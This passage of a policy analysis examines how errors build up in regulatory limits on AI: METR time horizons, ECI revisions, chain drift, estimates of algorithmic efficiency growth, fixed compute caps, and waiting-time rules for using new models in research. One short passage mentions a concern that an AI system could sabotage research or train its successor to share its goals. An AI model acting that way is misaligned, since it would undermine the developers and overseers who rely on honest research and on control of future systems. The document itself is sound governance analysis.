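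The large falls for GPT-4 may have another cause. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in a model's results in that range can change its estimated horizon a lot. If a regulator had set limits by counting doublings from GPT-4's horizon, the uncertainty in that starting value would have carried into every later limit.

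### Choosing the models that form the link

A regulator needs a conversion factor to carry an old limit over to the new suite, and the table gives several. A five-hour ceiling becomes 7.8 hours if the factor comes from GPT-5 alone, 5.4 hours if it comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2.1 hours if it comes from the later version of GPT-4. The average over the five most recent models gives 6.1 hours. Judging by how much those five differ, the average has a standard error of about a tenth of a doubling, compared with a fifth for a single model. The figure for the average assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is optimistic because all five were tested on the same tasks.

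The regulator also needs the old models to remain usable. METR left some out because they were no longer public, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, because running them would have required extensive changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It could run an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks only because OpenAI had not yet withdrawn them. To get a trend that included the years before 2023, METR had to join old estimates to new ones. A law with a fixed base would have to require developers to preserve the starting model in working order, possibly for decades.

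Changing the program that runs the tests can also disturb a link. When METR changed its tasks, it also switched from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect raised the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. Growth between the two models was 2.4-fold with Vivaria and 1.6-fold with Inspect. Luck in individual runs probably explains much of this difference, and three models that METR tested with both programs on the new tasks got nearly the same horizons. A regulator who had seen only one set of results would not have known how much the growth estimate could vary.

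### A correction and its effect on each limit

Five weeks after releasing the new suite, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its curve-fitting software had included a penalty on steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explains that the error raised the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

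Suppose a strong model had a measured horizon of 10 hours before the correction and 8 hours after it. Under a ceiling of 10 hours, the developer had stopped about a third of a doubling too early. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, so the developer had lost about four weeks of progress. After the correction, it could go straight to a true horizon of 10 hours.

Under a rate limit of one doubling, the next model's limit depends on whether the regulator corrects the base. If the regulator recalculates the base as 8 hours, the next model may reach 16 hours. If the regulator leaves 10 hours on record but measures the next model with the corrected method, that model may reach 20 hours, 2.5 times the older model's corrected horizon. Because a moving base starts from the most recent model, every later limit is also a quarter higher than it would have been with the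 correction.

Before the correction, the mistake also exaggerated growth from weak models to strong ones, so a rate limit would have been a little too strict. This error would not have grown without bound, because with one method and recorded values, the error in total growth depends only on the errors in the first and last measurements. For the same reason, a modelling mistake that lasts for years can do less harm than a series of small changes to the method.

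Other reasonable choices affect the result more than that mistake did. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent. A regulator who left out the public tasks as a precaution would therefore have reduced Claude Opus 4.6's measured growth over its predecessor by roughly a third or more. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at a few of them.

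### How each new suite could repeat the same bias

The human times for METR's tasks are uncertain. METR calculates that 80 per cent of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and in the January suite only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured times rather than estimates. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks. By METR's rough calculation, correcting for this would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, although a simpler check suggested a smaller reduction and METR remains very unsure. The correction made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

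A new suite with longer tasks would put the same model in the middle of the range, where the bias is small, but the next frontier model would be near the upper end. Suppose that horizons are accurate in the middle of a suite and overstated by a factor of 1.5 at its upper end. A regulator measures each gain on a single suite, with the older model in the middle and the newer one at the upper end, and multiplies the results. After three suites, the chained growth is overstated by a factor of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. If the regulator had compared the first model directly with the last on the newest suite, the growth would have been overstated by a factor of only 1.5.

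This bias affects every link and makes the rate limit stricter than intended. A rule that allowed one doubling per suite would seem to permit eightfold growth over three suites but would actually permit only 2.4-fold growth. Using both readings from the same suite protects a single comparison but lets the bias build up over many.

### Small revisions of the ECI

The ECI has changed less between editions. The two published scores for GPT-5 Pro, one of them rounded, differ by 0.2 to 1.2 points. At the frontier's recent pace, that difference would make a ceiling wrong by a month at most. Under a rate limit of 1.75 points a quarter, a regulator who mixed the two editions could lose an eighth to two thirds of the allowance to the same shift. Taking both scores from one edition avoids this, but the regulator then uses a new score for the older model each time, so any error the two models don't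 share accumulates.

Adding models can also change a rate that has already been measured. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that on Anthropic's own version of the index, the estimate of the company's recent pace rose from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9 times with the newer internal models. A limit of 1.8 times the earlier pace would have fallen between the two estimates, and both are well within the uncertainty.

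### Chain drift in price indexes

A statistical office that measures inflation has to replace products that shops stop selling, so it often compares each month's prices with the previous month's and multiplies the changes. The result can differ from a direct comparison of the first and final months, a long-standing problem that economists call chain drift.

In a simple example of how it arises, coffee and tea each cost £2 a packet, and shoppers buy ten packets of each. The next week coffee is on sale for £1, and they buy forty packets of coffee and ten of tea. In the third week coffee costs £2 again. A Laspeyres index, one of the standard formulas, compares the cost of the earlier week's shopping at each week's prices. From the first week to the second, the cost falls from £40 to £30, a factor of 0.75. From the second to the third, it rises from £60 to £100, a factor of 1.67. The product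 is 1.25, so the chained index shows 25 per cent inflation even though both prices are back where they started. Shoppers buy more coffee during the sale, so the index gives the price rise afterwards more weight than the earlier fall. If the same sale happened every month, the index would rise nearly fifteenfold in a year.

Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, examined this by calculating weekly, monthly and quarterly price changes from fifteen months of supermarket records for 19 categories of goods. For chained Laspeyres indexes, the choice of period made a difference of between 14.88 and 46,463.71 per cent, depending on the category. For the Fisher index, which treats the two periods' shopping symmetrically, the difference was between 0.28 and 29.73 per cent. Monthly data did not eliminate the drift, and in some cases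 neither did quarterly data.

AI test scores don't bounce up and down like supermarket prices, so errors of thousands of per cent are unlikely. But as with prices, the weight given to a task could be linked to changes in its score. Test designers add tasks that current models fail, and models fail some of those partly by bad luck, so the next model will seem to improve more than it has. Old tests with faulty questions have the opposite effect, because they hide real gains near the top. A regulator who keeps replacing tests could therefore get drift in either direction.

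Ivancic, Diewert and Fox's remedy was to compare every period in a window of about a year with every other, and combine the comparisons into one consistent set. Within the window, the measured change between two months is then the same whether they are compared directly or through other months. The ECI's joint fit has the same advantage, because within any one edition the gains between successive models add up exactly to the gain from first to last.

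### Drift in educational tests

Test publishers face a problem closer to the regulator's, because they need new questions every year but want scores to keep the same meaning. They reuse some questions from an old version in the new one, compare how students do on them, and adjust the new scores, a process called equating. Any errors in one version's scores carry over to the next.

The score scale of the SAT, an American university admissions test scored from 200 to 800, drifted in this way. In *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale* (1975), Modu and Stern compared versions from 1963 and 1973 directly instead of following the chain of versions between them. They found that the scale had drifted upwards by about 10 points, so a given score stood for slightly less skill in 1973 than in 1963. The average verbal score fell from 478 to 445 over the same period. If about 10 points of drift affected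 that average, the real decline was nearer 43 points than 33, and almost a quarter of it was missing from the reported scores.

A drift of about a point a year was negligible for any one student, whose score could easily differ by 30 points on another day. It mattered only to people who wanted to know how much had changed in ten years. A regulator with a rate limit likewise needs to know how much has changed over many successive periods.

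In *IRT Versus Conventional Equating Methods*, Petersen, Cook and Stocking (1983) equated a version of the SAT to itself through a series of other versions. Without error, every score would come back unchanged, so any difference at the end is accumulated error. Estimating the difficulty of all the versions' questions together, instead of joining separate estimates one at a time, gave the most stable results overall.

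Both fields therefore favour a joint fit over a chain, but a joint fit is harder to use in law because each new edition can change old scores, including the base from which a company has already calculated what it may build. Statistical offices face the same difficulty, because pensions and contracts depend on published inflation figures, which the offices generally don't revise. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox therefore move their window forward a month at a time and attach only the newest change to the published series. The result is still a chain, but each link draws on a whole year of comparisons.

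## When the estimate of algorithmic efficiency is wrong

A limit on effective compute can accumulate errors even if nobody changes a test. An auditor can count the physical operations in a training run, but a regulator that sets limits years ahead has to assume how fast methods will improve. If it assumes that efficiency triples every year, it cuts the permitted physical compute each year to a third of the previous year's level to hold effective compute steady. If the assumption is wrong, the error compounds every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 3 to 60 times.

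### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected usable results for 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They began with a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens in its training data, $D$:

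$$\ell = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, both growing exponentially with time. They fitted the growth rates that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones with the same $N$ and $D$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters and effective data every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The fitted doubling time for effective compute was about 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3.

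This fit estimates the quality of a model's methods from its publication date alone, so it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his 2026 review of the evidence. Laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, and the fit can't easily separate the two effects. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls that argument potentially devastating for his own paper.

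Ho, Denain and colleagues took a different route in 2025, starting from the capability scores on their benchmark scale. They assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ its physical training compute, $k$ the capability gained from more compute and $b$ the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

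Because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in $k$ change the estimate a lot. The first two Llama generations give estimated efficiency gains of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1, with a $k$ of 0.12, gives 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Following the models with the best methods, rather than those with the highest capability, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9×.

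The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of about a dozen levels on an index of benchmark scores, the post measures how fast the least training compute used to reach that level fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, with individual levels ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

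A commenter suspected that a few large, inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 were responsible. When the author excluded Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, because its results vary so widely and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. The commenter also thought the figures overstated catch-up, partly because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and partly because reasoning models shift some computation from training to use, which isn't counted in training compute. The commenter still agreed that 3 was too low. The author's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

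The post measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Later developers have an advantage because they can train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it was distilled from, using 3 per cent of the compute. A regulator who counted only the compute from DistilBERT's own training run would record a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

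Catch-up progress matters most for a ceiling at a level some developer has already reached, because others can use existing models to get there with less compute. A speed limit on the leading developer depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. The two kinds of limit may therefore need different growth factors.

Some estimates agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three halving times: 8 months from the 2024 result, 6 months from Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and 7½ months from a calculation based on the falling prices of open models. But the first concerns text prediction, the second is an executive's guess, and the third concerns the cost of using models, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right for a limit on training.

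Much of the spread comes from different definitions of capability. The low estimates mostly measure text prediction. Another low estimate, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is that better methods cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The higher estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training. Ho's best guess with post-training included is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and he warns that his guess might change from day to day. A regulator therefore has to say which capability it means before it can choose a number.

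### How the error compounds

Let $a$ be the true factor by which efficiency grows each year and $\hat a$ the regulator's estimate. Let $q$ be the developer's true efficiency when the rule begins and $\hat q$ the estimate of it.

Under a ceiling, the regulator wants to keep effective compute at or below $L$. In year $t$ it permits $L/(\hat q\,\hat a^{\,t})$ physical operations. The developer's true efficiency is then $q\,a^t$, so the effective compute it may really use is

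$$\frac{L}{\hat q\,\hat a^{\,t}} \times q\,a^t = L \times \frac{q}{\hat q} \times \left(\frac{a}{\hat a}\right)^t.$$

Under a rate limit, effective compute may grow by a factor $g$ each year. The regulator starts from the developer's last training run, which took $P$ physical operations, and lets physical compute change by a factor of $g/\hat a$ each year. The true effective compute after $t$ years is

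$$P\left(\frac{g}{\hat a}\right)^t \times q\,a^t = P\,q\,g^t \times \left(\frac{a}{\hat a}\right)^t.$$

The regulator meant to allow $P\,q\,g^t$. It never has to estimate $q$, because the developer's own model supplies the starting point. A rate limit therefore avoids the error in starting efficiency, but it has the same error in growth as the ceiling. If the regulator assumes threefold growth, both limits go wrong as follows.

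| True growth in efficiency per year | Permitted effective compute after 1 year, relative to the intended amount | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 times | 5.3 | 28 | 152 |

Suppose a speed limit is meant to let effective compute double each year. If the regulator assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples annually, it cuts physical compute by a third each year. If efficiency actually grows sixfold each year, effective compute quadruples annually, and the developer gets six years of permitted progress in three. If efficiency grows sixteenfold, the developer gets about ten years of permitted progress in the same three years.

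Overestimating efficiency growth can stop progress that the regulator meant to allow. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the cut in physical compute cancels the improvement in methods, and effective compute doesn't grow. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, each new model has to be weaker than the last. A ceiling intended to hold capability steady has the same effect if efficiency grows less than 3-fold a year. If it grows 2-fold a year, new models can use only 30 per cent of the intended effective compute after three years, so a developer could not retrain a model that it was already allowed to sell.

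Even a careful regulator that relied on the 2024 study alone would face errors of this size. It would assume annual growth by a factor of 2.8, but the study's confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3, so after three years the permitted effective compute could be anywhere from a quarter of the intended amount to 6.5 times it.

Unlike a rate limit, a ceiling also depends on an estimate of starting efficiency, and the error in that estimate may be large too. If Mustafa Suleyman is right that Microsoft built a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, Microsoft's methods are at least four times as efficient as OpenAI's were for that model. A ceiling calculated from OpenAI's efficiency would then be four times too loose for Microsoft on the first day. If the regulator also assumed that efficiency tripled each year when it actually grew sixfold, the ceiling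 would be 32 times too loose after three years, compared with 8 times for the rate limit. The two errors can also offset each other. If efficiency only doubled each year, Microsoft's ceiling would become less loose over time, be correct after nearly three and a half years and then become too strict.

Differences between developers can still make a rate limit inaccurate, because the regulator assumes the same growth factor for all of them. Suppose a company's methods are a quarter as efficient as its rival's, and it catches up by copying the rival's methods during a year in which the rival's efficiency triples. The company's efficiency grows twelvefold, so it gets four times as much effective compute as the regulator intended. The regulator can't correct for this because it never measured the gap between the two companies.

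These large errors in compute correspond to more modest errors in capability. In the formula of Ho, Denain and colleagues, multiplying effective compute by some factor adds $k$ times the natural logarithm of that factor to capability. With $k = 0.168$, an eightfold error adds 0.35 units, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year. A 152-fold error adds 0.84 units, or about a year and a half. The eightfold error is therefore about as large as the error in the first worked example, where the ECI ceiling was too loose by nearly seven months, but it keeps growing. If $k$ is lower than 0.168, efficiency must have grown faster to explain the same progress, but each multiplication of compute also adds less capability. The error in capability is therefore less uncertain than the error in compute.

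### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

So far we have assumed that a method's efficiency is the same whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found an important case in which this is false. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained small versions of both at several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed about 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with $3 \times 10^{16}$.

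Effective compute then has no single value, and its growth also depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer moves from the smaller of these transformers to the larger. With a transformer as the reference, effective compute rises 30-fold, the same as physical compute. With an LSTM as the reference, it rises 124-fold, from $6.3 \times 10^{15}$ to $7.8 \times 10^{17}$. A limit of 100-fold growth would therefore permit the step only with the transformer as the reference. In the earlier example, changing the reference method halved both models' effective compute and left their ratio unchanged, but that happens only if one method is more efficient than the other by the same factor at every scale.

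The disagreement can continue year after year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of a plainer transformer. If a regulator used the 63 per cent growth rate but defined its limit relative to the plainer transformer, its error would reach a factor of 4.3 after three years, even though both measurements were correct.

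Extrapolation to today's training runs adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 846 times at about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, even for a transformer that splits compute between parameters and data in the less efficient way common before 2022. But their LSTM experiments stop below $10^{17}$ operations, so this estimate depends on the trend continuing over a millionfold increase in scale. They also acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

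A regulator can't avoid the problem by combining published improvements that were measured one at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four modern features from a transformer separately, the efficiency losses multiplied to a factor of 3.43. When they removed all four together, the loss was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to a Model T engine, which may perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Papers introducing an improvement also tended to report larger gains from it than later comparisons did.

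Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the historical growth rate has different implications for a limit. Frontier training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, and larger runs gained more from the transformer even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency at the frontier rose 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23-fold a year, and that scale-dependent changes account for 89 per cent of this rise on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{15}$ operations, all the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of only 6.3-fold over the LSTM.

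A limit that slows the growth of physical compute should therefore also slow the growth of efficiency. Suppose that efficiency has tripled each year, with new methods contributing a factor of 2 and larger training runs a factor of 1.5. If a regulator freezes physical compute, efficiency only doubles each year. A rule based on the historical factor of 3 would then be too strict, by the amounts in the table's second row, even though that factor was correct before the freeze.

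The size of this effect is unknown, because scale doesn't explain everything. If methods had become 10 times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gain. He also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data.

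### Caps that nobody adjusts

A regulator could avoid estimating efficiency growth by setting a permanent, fixed cap on physical compute. In the formulas above, this is equivalent to assuming that efficiency never grows, so $\hat a = 1$ and the permitted effective compute rises by the full factor $a$ every year. Suppose the cap is $10^{26}$ operations and a dangerous capability would take $10^{28}$ with today's methods. A developer could reach it within the cap after just over four years if efficiency triples each year, after two and a half years if it grows sixfold, and after twenty months if it grows sixteenfold. A fixed cap on physical compute therefore acts as a speed limit on capability, and the speed it allows depends on how fast researchers improve their methods.

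Adjusting the cap shifts the range of possible outcomes without narrowing it. If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, the cap permits 512 times as much effective compute after three years as it would if efficiency doubled each year, whatever growth rate the regulator assumed. The regulator can choose only whether the limit is more likely to be too loose or too strict. Narrowing the range requires measuring efficiency again.

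Barnett argues that governments would have to keep lowering a training threshold as methods improve, but couldn't do so indefinitely. Dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. He concludes that a lasting restriction would also need limits on research into more efficient methods.

The compute cap might only partly slow research on algorithmic efficiency, even though researchers need compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. If a regulator had capped researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, they could still have developed about half of the innovations.

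The count gives every innovation equal weight and leaves out failed experiments and later tests at large scale, so it is a poor guide to how much efficiency growth would have survived the cap. But the transformer needed only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform in under four hours. The cap would not have prevented its invention, though it would have kept developers from using it at the scales where its advantage over the LSTM was largest. Innovations also take more compute to develop than they used to. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation that needs substantial compute will take about $10^{24}$ operations, so a cap near that level might slow research.

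Limits on measured capability don't require an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If a regulator limits log-perplexity, the ECI or the time horizon, a developer whose methods improve faster than expected reaches the limit with less compute. The developer must still predict how capable a planned model will be, and may overshoot the limit if it underestimates its own progress. But that mistake affects only one model, and the next measurement reflects the improvement, whatever its source.

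The main argument for physical compute is that governments that distrust each other can check it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could locate AI chips, check records of their use and show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. They call the science of evaluating models immature and doubt that it can yet verify many important properties. They also list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. A regulator that chooses physical compute gets a number that inspectors can confirm, but the capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes every year. With a capability measure, the regulator doesn't have to predict how fast methods improve, but it faces all the difficulties of testing and comparison described above.

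### When AI speeds up the research

Regular updating would remove most of the error if efficiency grew steadily. Suppose the regulator measures efficiency growth every year and uses last year's figure for the coming year. Write $a_s$ for the true growth in year $s$. After $T$ years, the accumulated error is

$$\frac{a_1}{a_0} \times \frac{a_2}{a_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{a_T}{a_{T-1}} = \frac{a_T}{a_0}.$$

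All the growth factors cancel except the first and last. If growth is constant, there is no error. But suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, triples again in the rule's first year, and then grows sixfold in the second and twelvefold in the third. After three years, the limit is four times too loose. If the data take two years to arrive instead of one, it is eight times too loose, the same as if the regulator had never updated its estimate. A regulator who relied on the 2024 study would be further behind, because the study's figure is an average over 2012 to 2023.

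The error is therefore largest when growth has sped up most, which is when the limit matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement. A ceiling and a rate limit on effective compute would both be off by this factor. With a limit on measured capability, faster research would show up directly as higher scores.

Cunningham and colleagues set out when such an acceleration would sustain itself. In their basic model, past improvements in efficiency affect the rate of new ones in two ways. They can make further improvements harder to find, because researchers have already taken the easy steps, and they produce more capable models that help with the research. The model expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if

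$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new improvements, $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$ the effect of capability on the pace of research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the feedback is self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports gives about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, so the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining. But they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon.

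The condition holds training compute and human labour fixed, so if research passed the threshold, efficiency growth could keep accelerating under a frozen cap on physical compute. A shortage of compute for experiments might prevent this. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found might also prevent it, because new methods would bring smaller gains if developers couldn't train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues treat both as possible bottlenecks, and they name efficiency growth inside AI companies as one of the biggest unknowns. Outsiders can't observe this growth rate, though regulators would need it most during an acceleration.

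Other signs might appear earlier. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how much compute goes to each use, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips rather than staff. Companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers may need such data to adjust regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. If researchers at one company handed most of their experiments to AI systems within a few months, a regulator would have reason to doubt last year's efficiency estimate before any new model showed it was wrong. The regulator would still have to guess how much the automation speeds up efficiency growth.

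### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

AI companies first used effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required them after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough.

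An error in the efficiency estimate does less harm in a testing trigger than in a limit that runs for years. Suppose a company's physical compute grows 4.2-fold a year, and the company believes its algorithmic efficiency triples each year when it really grows sixfold. If it tests after each estimated fourfold increase in effective compute, it tests after six and a half months, when the true increase is 5.8-fold. With a twofold trigger, it tests after a little over three months, when the true increase is 2.4-fold. The error doesn't build up from one trigger to the next, because each test examines the model itself and the company then counts from the newly tested model.

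Both companies later relied less on the multiple. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but added a second, which was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Training compute captures these improvements poorly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead covered every frontier model the company planned to release, along with internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. OpenAI no longer had to estimate effective compute to know that a new release needed testing, but it had to judge what counted as a substantial advance for internal systems.

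## Speed limits set as waiting times

A regulator could also try to slow AI development without measuring capability. It would set a minimum age for models that developers use to build better ones, and check compliance by date. Proposals from 2026 include waits of two weeks, two to three months, and nine months.

### From two weeks to nine months

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes legislation and some voluntary first steps by Anthropic, including a 14-day wait. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*,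 a critical blog post. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Amodei proposes a law that would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). An agency could substantially lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between full recursive self-improvement and the routine jobs AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code that filters training data.

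The AI Futures Project's age rule would keep a company from using a model in AI research until nine months after the model's training ends. The group calls nine months a best guess. It expects the rule to delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it. In the group's modelling, the age rule allows faster progress than the group's proposed compute allocations at low capability levels, but slower progress at high ones.

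The group calls the version with an ECI threshold more complicated but doesn't say why. Its discussion of measurement suggests one reason is that auditors would need to see test results for unreleased models, and the tests should include private benchmarks. Someone would also have to choose the threshold and decide when to raise it, whereas under an age rule the set of permitted models grows automatically as models get older. The group thinks a permanent threshold would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

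### Dates and classifications

These rules replace a capability score with one date and one or two classifications.

| Rule | Clock starts | Models that must wait | Work they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 days | End of training | Those that advance the frontier | Research to make future models more capable |
| Proposed law, 60 to 90 days | End of training | Those with significantly greater capabilities | Improving the capabilities of future frontier models |
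| AI Futures Project, about 9 months | End of training | All | AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety and monitoring |

A developer's records should show when a training run stopped to within a day, an error of less than 2 per cent in a 60-day wait. No capability measure is nearly that precise. It is harder to decide which run counts as the end of training. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, on 1 March. It finishes post-training on 1 May and has an improved version ready to release on 1 July. If a 60-day clock starts on 1 March, it runs out on 30 April, before the finished model exists, so the wait doesn't delay the developer. If the clock starts on 1 July, the improved version has to wait until 30 August. The choice matters less under a nine-month rule, because the four months between the two start dates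 are less than half of that wait but about twice a 60-day one.

Frequent updates make this worse. If every update restarts the waiting period, a developer that updates its model monthly always does its research with a version at least two months old. If updates don't restart it, the model can keep improving without another wait.

To decide which models must wait, Anthropic has to compare each new model with earlier ones. An ordinal measure is enough, because Anthropic only needs to know which model is better. It also has to decide whose best model counts as the frontier. If the frontier is the best model in the industry, a company in second place can improve quickly without ever having to wait. That company needs a measure that works across companies to know that it is second.

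Enforcing the legal version would also require measuring how much better the new model is. Suppose "significantly greater" means at least 3 ECI points above the previous model, and each score has an independent random error of 1 point. A model that is really 4 points better then has a 24 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and avoiding the wait, and one that is 2 points better has a 24 per cent chance of having to wait. A 1-point error in a score limit lets a developer go about 1 point too far, but here it can remove the whole wait or impose an unintended one of 60 to 90 days.

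Even without measurement error, models can avoid the waiting time if they improve in small steps. Five successive models that each gain 2 points gain 10 in total, but none is 3 points better than the one before. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each new model with the best model already cleared for research, so the second of the five would have to wait.

The age rule avoids these comparisons because it applies to every model, but it also delays the use of harmless models. A developer might train a small, cheap model that is weaker than everything it already uses, and still have to leave it idle for nine months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) defines a lag that would allow such a model, since a company may use either models of the required age or newer ones that are no more capable. Applying this exception again requires ranking models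 by capability.

All three rules also have to separate forbidden work from permitted work, and much AI research fits both categories. A tool that helps safety researchers diagnose why a model misbehaves may also help engineers fix a training run. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate them. It thinks recognising AI research at all is doable "with some iteration", and would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too complex.

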